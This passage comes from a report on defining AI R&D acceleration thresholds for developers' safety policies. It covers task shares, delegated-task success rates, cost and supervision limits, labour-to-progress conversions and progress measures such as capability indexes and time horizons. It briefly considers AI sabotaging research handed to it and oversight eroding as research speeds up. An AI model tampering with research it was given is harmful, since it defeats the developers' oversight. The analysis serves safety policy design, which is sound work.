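| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
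| 100% | No limit | 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |

Time spent checking AI's work limits output most when AI does nearly all the work. If checking takes a fifth as long as people once took to do the work, automating 90% of it multiplies output by less than four instead of by ten, and automating all of it multiplies output by at most five. A company can get more output by checking less, which is one reason faster research can reduce oversight.

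These limits assume that every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. But researchers can change how they work when part of it becomes much easier, for instance by trying a hundred variants of a method instead of thinking hard about which three to try. Tadepalli's model allows for this, so in that model AI labour for half of the tasks could raise output by up to six times, above the twofold limit.

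Measuring the share by AI's output leads to the opposite mistake, because 90% of the code can be much less than 90% of the work. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would rise by much less than tenfold, and probably less than twofold, because people use AI to write a lot of very low-value code. The twofold guess looks low for Anthropic today, but the reasoning is sound.

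Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to convert a share of AI-led work into a speed-up. If research kept its old mix of tasks, AI would have to save 90% of researchers' time to produce the tenfold uplift in Cotra's rough estimate. Claude led only 26% of the work in August, and if it saved time only on that work, the speed-up would be at most about 1.35 times. Claude presumably saves a great deal of time on collaborative tasks as well, and its share may have grown by October. The tenfold estimate may also be too high. The index can't determine which of these explains the gap, so a drafter should not treat the share of AI-led work as a measure of speed.

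### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI published a different kind of task share on November 18, in the second of its two reports on research acceleration. It estimated how often its agents completed tasks assigned by researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

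Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. One engineer might therefore be much easier for AI to replace than another with the same title and experience.

Higher success rates can matter more than they appear to. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's work takes 36 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch. Delegating the task would then save about five minutes on average at March's success rate and about 47 at October's. Under these assumptions, delegation saves time only if the success rate is higher than the ratio of checking time to task time. The real savings are probably larger, because a failed attempt often contains something useful and can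 be rescued with a short correction.

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research. Suppose researchers give their agents 100 tasks and the agents finish 23. The researchers learn which tasks the agents can't do and delegate only 50 the next month, and the agents finish the same 23. The success rate has doubled to 46%, even though the agents are no better and do no more work. The rate can also hide improvement. If better agents encourage researchers to delegate 200 tasks, many of them harder, and the agents finish 46, the rate is still 23% although the agents are doing twice as much.

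OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, and it used an updated method for the comparison. Researchers did not delegate less overall. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work in mid-August, and The Rundown AI puts the October average at 5.7 per researcher. OpenAI had also reported in September that its staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should have made success harder. So at least part of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

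OpenAI's September analysis had another possible bias. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. AI generally does best at work with a clear outcome, so leaving out the rest probably raised the success rate. A threshold based on task share should use a sample of everything the researchers did, including the tasks they didn't give to AI. Anthropic's index comes closer to this, though it too can miss work that leaves no written record.

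### The automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company targets of having an AI that could help with research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and one that could work as a researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defined a "research intern" as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

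OpenAI's definition describes a set of tasks rather than the whole job its title implies, and it leaves out much of what a human intern does. When an assignment is badly defined, a good intern can often work out what the supervisor really needs or discover that the question is the wrong one. Interns also learn over the months, remember what the team has tried, and explain their results to people who weren't involved. An internship is partly a trial for a permanent job, so the company also learns whether it could trust the person with work that nobody supervises closely.

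The definition doesn't require a success rate either. A system that only occasionally completes a task of several days would meet it, but few teams would keep an intern with that record. OpenAI's October estimate of 35% unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours suggests that success on longer tasks was far from routine. But the definition allows human direction, so a system that needed corrections along the way would still qualify.

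eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions against reading OpenAI's count of agent workdays as a number of researchers replaced. An agent that spends a day on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total. A milestone like this is useful for announcing progress, but a safety threshold with the same wording would leave the developer free to decide almost everything that matters.

The next target, an AI researcher, is much closer to a whole role. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced, so the step from intern to researcher adds the work that people had delegated least.

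### What the AI may cost

An AI that can do a job at enormous expense has little effect on how much research gets done. Suppose 100 researchers cost a company $50 million a year in pay and overheads, and a team of AI systems could do the same work equally well. If the comparison covers only these labour costs, three possible prices give very different results:

| Cost of the AI team relative to people | Annual cost of replacing all 100 | Researchers' worth of AI work that $50 million buys | Within Anthropic's factor of 5? | "Approximately comparable", as Google requires? |
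|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | $50 million | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 times | $250 million | 20 | Yes, just | Probably not |
| 20 times | $1 billion | 5 | No | No |

If the AI cost the same as people, the company could double its research labour for another $50 million. If it cost five times as much, the company would lose money by replacing anyone, but might still buy the equivalent of 100 extra researchers if it couldn't hire enough good people. At twenty times the cost, it would probably use the AI only for a few urgent problems. A government could afford the $1 billion for the equivalent of 100 researchers, though, and might pay it if it had chips but few experts.

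A generous cost limit also gives earlier warning. If the cost of the AI team halved every six months, it would fall from twenty times the human cost to about 1.25 times in two years. At that rate, a threshold that allowed twenty times the human cost would be met about two years before one that required roughly equal costs. Costs might fall faster or more slowly, so the amount of extra warning is uncertain.

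Cost matters less for sabotage, because once a company has handed its research to AI, the AI has the same opportunity to tamper with it whether it is cheap or expensive. A drafter worried mainly about sabotage could drop the cost clause for any model the company already uses this way.

The clause also has to specify which price counts. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. These amounts are based on the prices customers pay, not on what running the agents costs OpenAI, as The Rundown AI noted of OpenAI's earlier figures. If a developer's own cost were a fifth of the list price, an AI team that cost five times as much as a human team at list prices would cost the developer the same as the human team. The developer's own cost is the better measure for its internal research, but outsiders can check the list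 price more easily.

A definition of replacement needs a speed requirement as well as a cost limit. The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* describes a level at which AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely, while being at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. With only a cost limit, an AI that took three years to do one year's work could count as a replacement if it was cheap enough.

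### How much supervision

Whether a model can do a job often depends on how much help it gets. In OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same agents could therefore pass a threshold that permits interventions and fail one that doesn't.

A fair test would allow the AI about as much supervision as a person in the same job receives. For an entry-level researcher, that might be a weekly meeting and help when stuck. For an entire research staff, it would be close to none, because the AI would also be replacing the people who normally supervise researchers.

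The drafter should limit total supervision, because an AI can substitute well for one junior researcher and still need too much attention to replace a hundred. If each AI needs an hour of a senior researcher's time a day, one senior researcher can supervise about eight. If each needs four hours, one can supervise only two, and a company would need fifty senior researchers to supervise a hundred.

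A threshold based on how much freedom AI actually has creates a different problem. The Rundown AI recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The work was not fully autonomous because a person had to approve it. But if engineers approve nearly every such fix unchanged, the AI is already doing the job, and a developer could stay below a full-autonomy threshold for years by continuing to require approval. A better definition would ignore approvals that rarely change the result, though the developer would still have good reason to keep them as a precaution.

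### The job as of which year

Jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher spent 25 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and running experiments, 10 hours analysing results, and 5 hours deciding what to try next. AI then takes over the coding and experiments. The researcher still works 40 hours, but spends them analysing far more results, choosing more experiments and directing agents. AI now does more than 60% of the 2024 job but very little of the current one, which consists of what AI can't yet do.

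If a whole-role threshold refers to the job as it exists when the threshold is assessed, it gets harder to meet with every task that AI takes over. Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify a year for its "entire set" of research scientists and research engineers. If the company stopped hiring engineers whose work AI could do, those who remained would increasingly be the ones AI couldn't replace. By contrast, in its threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic considers what a team would need in a world with access only to the best AI models of, for example, 2023. OpenAI's High level also has a fixed year, 2024.

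Task shares have the same weakness. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. In a small example from OpenAI, one team used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments, but stopped after attendance fell as coding agents got better at such problems. A list of the team's tasks from 2024 would include these sessions, so AI would get credit for taking them over, but a list from late 2026 might omit them.

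Fixing the year also has a drawback. AI might eventually do everything that researchers did in 2024 while people remained essential in jobs that did not exist then, so the threshold would be met before AI had fully replaced people. For a safety policy this is the better error, since the precautions would arrive early and the standard would not move. A developer that adopts a fixed year needs a good record of the old job, so it should publish a list of tasks, with the hours people spent on each, while its staff still remember how they worked.

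## Defining the speed-up

A threshold based on speed doesn't need a job description, but the drafter has to specify what is speeding up. "Twice as fast" can mean that researchers get twice as much done, that better methods arrive twice as quickly, or that overall AI capability grows twice as fast. Under common assumptions, doubling researchers' output makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress takes about nine times the research labour.

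### Why doubling the pace squares the yearly gain

AI progress compounds, so the gain from one year multiplies the gain from the year before. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubled progress fits two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by 9 twice, for a total of 81:

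gain in a year at *k* times the usual pace = (usual yearly gain)^*k*

Doubling the yearly gain from ninefold to eighteenfold would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, not twice as fast. A ninefold gain is slightly more than three doublings, and an eighteenfold gain adds just one more.

At OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up, effective compute would grow 9^5-fold, or about 59,000-fold, in a year and 243-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't express its threshold in effective compute, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

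Squaring also magnifies any error in the baseline. If the usual gain is 6x a year, doubled progress means 36x, but if the usual gain is 12x, it means 144x.

### From overall progress to research labour

Suppose AI speeds up research while the company's training compute keeps growing threefold a year. To reach 81, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. When compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, the overall pace is the average of their two paces, and compute's pace stays at 1:

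*k* = (algorithmic speed-up + 1) / 2

algorithmic speed-up = 2*k* − 1

The next conversion is from algorithms to labour. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and economists often combine two such inputs with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each gets a power of one half. As long as experiment compute grows no faster than usual, algorithmic progress then speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, and the labour required is the square of the algorithmic speed-up:

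labour uplift = (2*k* − 1)²

| | Labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour doubles | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall progress doubles (Anthropic) | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Overall progress is five times as fast (OpenAI) | 81 times | 9 times | 5 times |

OpenAI's speed-up factor is two and a half times Anthropic's, but on these assumptions reaching it requires nine times as much labour uplift. Training compute contributes the same amount per month as it did before the speed-up, so algorithmic improvements have to supply nine-tenths of the progress at OpenAI's threshold, compared with half in an ordinary year.

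The conversion also helps interpret Google DeepMind's 2025 change of example from tripled algorithmic progress to doubled AI progress. If "AI progress" means growth in effective compute and algorithms contribute half of it, the two examples describe the same speed-up. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, tripling their pace makes overall progress 2.3 times as fast, so the change lowered the threshold. If they contribute 40%, tripling their pace makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, so the change raised the threshold.

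Confusing a gain in labour with a gain in overall progress can make a large acceleration sound ordinary. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's findings that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They stressed that this matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By the formulas above, making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take nearly six times the labour, whereas making employees 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by only about 15%.

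### How much the assumptions matter

Neither of the equal weights is well established. If algorithms normally account for a share *s* of overall progress, and labour has a power of *w* in the production function, the formulas become:

algorithmic speed-up = 1 + (*k* − 1) / *s*

labour uplift = (algorithmic speed-up)^(1/*w*)

| Overall speed-up | Algorithms' share of progress | Algorithmic speed-up required | Labour required if *w* = 0.7 | If *w* = 0.5 | If *w* = 0.3 |
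|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | One third | 4 times | 7 times | 16 times | 102 times |
| 2 times | Half | 3 times | 5 times | 9 times | 39 times |
| 2 times | Two thirds | 2.5 times | 4 times | 6 times | 21 times |
| 5 times | One third | 13 times | 39 times | 169 times | About 5,200 times |
| 5 times | Half | 9 times | 23 times | 81 times | About 1,500 times |
| 5 times | Two thirds | 7 times | 16 times | 49 times | About 660 times |

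The labour needed to double the overall rate of progress depends moderately on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms contribute about 41% of progress, and doubling the rate takes about 12 times the labour. With the growth rates in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which included improvements after pretraining, algorithms contribute about 60%, and doubling the rate takes about seven times the labour.

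The weight on labour matters far more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses 0.55 but treats anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible. Assuming algorithms contribute two-thirds of progress, Greenblatt calculates that doubling the overall rate of progress takes about 5.3 times the labour. He puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at about eight times.

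Anthropic's own figure was much higher. In the Mythos Preview system card, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt was very sceptical. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, a 40-fold requirement implies a labour weight of about 0.3, at the bottom of his plausible range. He allows that Anthropic's survey may have captured general impressions rather than a precise notion of uplift, in which case the 40-fold figure isn't comparable with the other estimates.

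The disagreement affects whether a developer can use its staff's productivity to show that it hasn't crossed the threshold. An eightfold uplift would be enough for a doubling on Greenblatt's assumptions, but only a fifth of what is needed on Anthropic's. A company that argues from labour uplift should publish the weights it used, because the conclusion can depend on them.

### Cotra's derivation

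Cotra followed the same steps to reach a range of four to nine times the labour for Anthropic. To double overall progress through software alone, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to between two and three times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain, and then squared it.

At the low end of that range, algorithms improve only twice as fast. If algorithms and compute contribute equally, overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The low end would fit if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

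Cotra's final estimate of about ten also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips used to offset this, but the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain faster progress.

This effect can be very large. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further gains twice as hard to find, which is close to Tadepalli's central estimate. In an ordinary year efficiency triples, and hiring and new chips triple the research effort to match. If methods improve three times as fast, efficiency rises 27-fold in a year, and so must research effort. Hiring and chips supply a factor of three, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of nine. Under the square-root rule, that takes 81 times as much labour, which multiplies the original ninefold uplift to more than 700-fold by the end of the year. If further gains become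 twice as hard only after each fourfold improvement, the uplift at the end of the year is 81-fold.

Under the steeper assumption, Cotra's tenfold estimate fits the low end of the range better than the high end. If methods improve twice as fast, the required uplift rises from fourfold to tenfold in about five months, which is consistent with several months of acceleration. If they improve three times as fast, it passes tenfold within a couple of weeks. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

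Any threshold expressed as labour uplift should therefore specify a duration. Ninefold uplift might be enough to start a doubling but far too little to sustain it for a year. OpenAI's requirement that a fivefold pace last several months is harder to meet in the last month than in the first, even though the required pace is the same.

### What counts as more labour

The labour multiplier can mean several things. Cotra estimates what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, in which the same people work faster at everything. Parallel labour acceleration, in which the company grows by hiring similar people, is worth much less for the same multiplier.

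A company could also ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The answer tends to overstate the real gain in research, because people use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. For example, if a researcher has AI make a chart that would have taken two days by hand but was only worth an hour of their time, the company would count two days saved.

METR avoided this problem in a small experiment by keeping the task the same (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If this held for all research labour, the equal-weight formulas would give 1.3 times the algorithmic progress and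 under 1.2 times the overall progress. The gain over working without AI would presumably be larger, since the comparison was with another AI model. But the experiment covered only one well-defined task, the kind of work that current models do best.

Kwa (2026) tried to infer labour uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers once spent half their time coding and that AI sped up nothing else. With a Cobb-Douglas function for coding and other work, these assumptions imply that research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

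This result hardly changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes quick, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to explain the eightfold increase. If they are easy to substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller hourly gain explains the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel, so Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about substitution.

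The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job and may help less with the code that matters most. After allowing for both, Kwa got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 in one calculation, though his central estimate was about 2.5.

Kwa then used Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 to convert the 2.8 into a 1.8-fold speed-up of research, and estimated that doubling the pace of research would take about 3.5 times the labour. Greenblatt's figure with the same weight is 5.3, because it is for doubling the pace of all AI progress, including the third that comes from larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up. Including that third in Kwa's estimate makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. The same company could truthfully report speed-ups of 8, 2.8, 1.8 and 1.5, depending on whether it was describing code, labour, research or overall progress.

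Research can move quickly even when the AI multiplier is low. Kwa points out that research compute was tripling every year, which doesn't count as AI uplift. If compute rose eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, total research effort would be about five times its starting level. Harder problems would absorb some of that effort, but safety staff would still have far more research to keep up with.

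### Is the production function right?

The conversions depend on a formula that researchers have mostly assumed. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used a Cobb-Douglas function for scientists and compute, and acknowledged that this assumes compute can substitute for scientists to a substantial degree. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) used the same function, with computers as capital and people in AI-related occupations as labour. Agreement between such models is weak evidence for the formula, because they share the assumption.

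Cobb-Douglas sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so extra labour can speed up progress without limit, though each addition helps less. With a lower elasticity, the gain from extra labour has a ceiling. If labour and experiments start with equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour would only double the pace of algorithmic progress, making overall progress 1.5 times as fast. At any elasticity below about 0.61, labour alone could never double overall progress, so Anthropic could not reach its speed-up threshold without more compute for experiments.

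The two estimates by Whitfill and Wu fall on opposite sides of that line. With their higher elasticity of 2.58, doubling overall progress takes about six times the labour instead of nine, and a fivefold speed-up takes about 22 times instead of 81. With their estimate near 0, neither is possible through labour alone. But the wider of their two error margins for that estimate extends to about 0.7, where roughly 26 times the labour would double progress. They also assumed that AI did none of the research during the years they studied, so they had no data on what happens when labour grows much faster than experiments.

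Greenblatt expects his formula to hold reasonably well for increases of less than about thirtyfold. That range covers most estimates of the increase needed for a doubling, but not the 81-fold increase that a fivefold speed-up requires with equal weights. The 81-fold figure is therefore not a reliable forecast of what OpenAI would observe at its threshold.

Company accounts could help settle the weight on labour. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight. If it spends $3 on chips for experiments for every $1 on researchers, labour has a weight of 0.25, and doubling overall progress takes 81 times the labour instead of nine times. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into categories including research compute and staff, but it couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff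 costs. Anthropic could publish its ratio of chip spending to researcher spending without revealing anything about its methods.

A more basic objection is that research labour isn't a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this implausible result by dividing research into separate tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them. A ninefold uplift then requires AI that can do at least 58% of the tasks, however cheap it is to run, and an 81-fold uplift requires at least 82%. If the tasks could not substitute for each other, the minimum shares would be 89% and 99%.

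Tadepalli took the 0.61 from a model of automation in the wider economy, not from data on AI research, and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. The objection does not depend on the exact value.

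## Choosing the measure of progress and the baseline

Saying that the pace of AI progress has doubled means comparing it with another pace. Anyone drafting a speed-up threshold therefore has to choose how to measure progress and which earlier or hypothetical pace to use as the baseline. These choices can matter as much as the speed-up factor itself, because the same year of research can be a threefold speed-up against one baseline and a 1.3-fold speed-up against another.

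### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods, relative to an older model | The developer; outsiders can only estimate it |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Divide the compute an old method needs for a given score by the compute the new one needs | The developer; outsiders only for published methods |
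| Time between generations | Count the days between two models | Anyone, once both models are public |
| Capabilities index | Fit many models' scores on many benchmarks to one scale | Anyone with enough scores; only the developer for its unreleased models |
| Time horizon | Time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time | An evaluator with access to the model and money for human trials |

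Effective compute has a natural unit, since a ninefold increase means the same thing in any year, but the contribution from better algorithms is hard to measure. If a new training method lets a model repair large programs, and the old method could not do so on any affordable budget, nobody can measure how much compute the old method would have needed. The measured savings also depend on the test. A new method might cut the compute needed tenfold for programming and twofold for writing, and a developer could report either figure.

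Algorithmic efficiency by itself is closer to what human or AI researchers produce, and adding chips doesn't directly raise it. But to measure it properly, a developer has to keep its old methods working and use chips to rerun them. Algorithmic efficiency also covers only part of progress.

Time between generations is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to distort, because the company controls its own releases. The result also depends on which release date is used. By Todd's reading of Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress and arrived two months after the previous model, which is three times the usual pace. Counting to a full release a month later would lower that to twice the usual pace. The date of first internal use is the better choice for a research threshold, because the model can start speeding up research then.

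### How a capabilities index works

A single benchmark helps an assessor compare models only for a while, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones pass almost everything. An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combined 37 when Todd described it in the spring.

The usual technique is item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. Each model gets a capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*, for how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

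expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The fit can place older models and the latest ones on the same scale even if some models haven't been run on every benchmark. If a few models have been run on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. These comparisons are least reliable at the top of the scale, where only a few models have scored well on the hardest benchmarks.

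On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 130 on the index would score 27%, a model at 140 would score 50%, and a model at 150 would score 73%. If developers gain 10 index points a year over this range, the benchmark score rises by 23 percentage points each year. If the pace then doubles, the next year's model reaches 170 and scores 95%, a rise of 22 percentage points. Someone watching only this benchmark would see no acceleration. Another 20-point gain on the index would raise the score by just 4 percentage points, and a few errors in the answer key could hide that rise.

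If the slope of the index doubles, models are therefore moving through benchmark difficulty twice as fast. This doesn't imply that models are twice as capable, that any particular score rises twice as quickly, or that researchers get twice as much done.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and Todd passes on a report that Anthropic mistakenly gave that value to a later version of the model, which made its scores too high. An error like this doesn't necessarily affect a threshold based on the ratio between two slopes, because adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, leaves that ratio unchanged.

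The measured speed-up depends on how an index spaces the models it ranks. One index might put a developer's last three yearly models at 120, 130 and 150, which means the pace of progress doubled. Another index, built from different benchmarks, might rank the models in the same order but put them at 120, 130 and 143, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. On this view, claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down have no firm meaning beyond the particular measure used.

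A drafter can accept most of that argument and still use an index. A threshold needs a measure that people agree on beforehand, not the true scale of intelligence, so a policy can define progress as points on a named index. The drafter should still check that the points correspond to something, such as growth in effective compute. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added roughly the same number of points in the years before AI helped with research, then a doubled slope is at least comparable to a doubling of the rate of effective scaling.

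The choice of benchmarks can affect whether AI progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but not on WeirdML V2. That benchmark tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch cautioned that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index leans more towards programming and long tasks than Epoch's does. That would make it less suitable for measuring AI in general, but perhaps more suitable for measuring AI that does AI research.

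The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica. A company catching up with its rivals can double its own pace without moving the frontier faster. Including unreleased models can raise the estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but adding the internal ones suggests a lasting change of pace. A policy that counts unreleased models should require the developer to give their scores and dates to an outside evaluator, because people outside the company can't otherwise check them.

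### Time horizon

Time horizon measures AI progress in hours of human work instead of index points. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than the people did.

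A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results from a larger set of tasks. It found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

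METR also gave models work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find progress on hard-to-score tasks, but the 3.6-month doubling time doesn't measure it.

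The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version took people eight hours or more. Soon afterwards, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributed this result partly to a nearly saturated benchmark. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable.

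Longer tasks are expensive to add, because having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of work. Even with enough money to add them, the time an expert takes becomes a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model once models routinely beat the experts.

The estimate of how fast time horizons grow can be reliable even when each model's horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Time horizon is therefore better suited to a threshold based on a change in the growth rate than to one set at a fixed length, such as two months. The true doubling time could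 still differ from the estimate if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because they would have finished the long ones unusually quickly. This possible bias remains untested.

How hard it is to multiply an AI's time horizon by a given amount depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range before 2025, which probably made progress in that period look faster than it was and would make any later acceleration look smaller.

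A harder objection is that success on tidy tasks may not carry over to a company's real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from capability indexes with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Some tasks that staff delegate may be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, and a constant gap would not affect a multiplier. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, a threshold based on time horizon could be met while research inside the company is speeding up far less than the threshold suggests.

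A capabilities index with a fixed method is probably the best of the five measures for a threshold meant to cover AI progress as a whole. It covers more kinds of work than time horizon, and outsiders can compute it for public models, which they can't do reliably for effective compute. A developer should publish the list of benchmarks and the rule for replacing saturated ones in advance. Otherwise it could choose the replacements after seeing how they affect the slope.

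### What a change of baseline does

The measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. By that figure, progress is 1.9 times as fast as the historical pace, 1.7 times as fast as in 2024 and 1.2 times as fast as in early 2025. These ratios are approximate because the tasks have changed since 2025.

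An invented series allows a comparison of all the baselines that the developers have used. A developer's best model gains this many points on a capabilities index each year:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 24 |

The developer produces one generation of models a year, and AI first contributes significantly to its research in 2025. Its analysts estimate that without AI it would have gained 10 points in 2026.

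| Baseline | Points a year | Speed-up in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 to early 2024 | 8 | 3.0 times |
| 2024 alone | 15 | 1.6 times |
| "Historical rates", taken as the previous year | 18 | 1.3 times |
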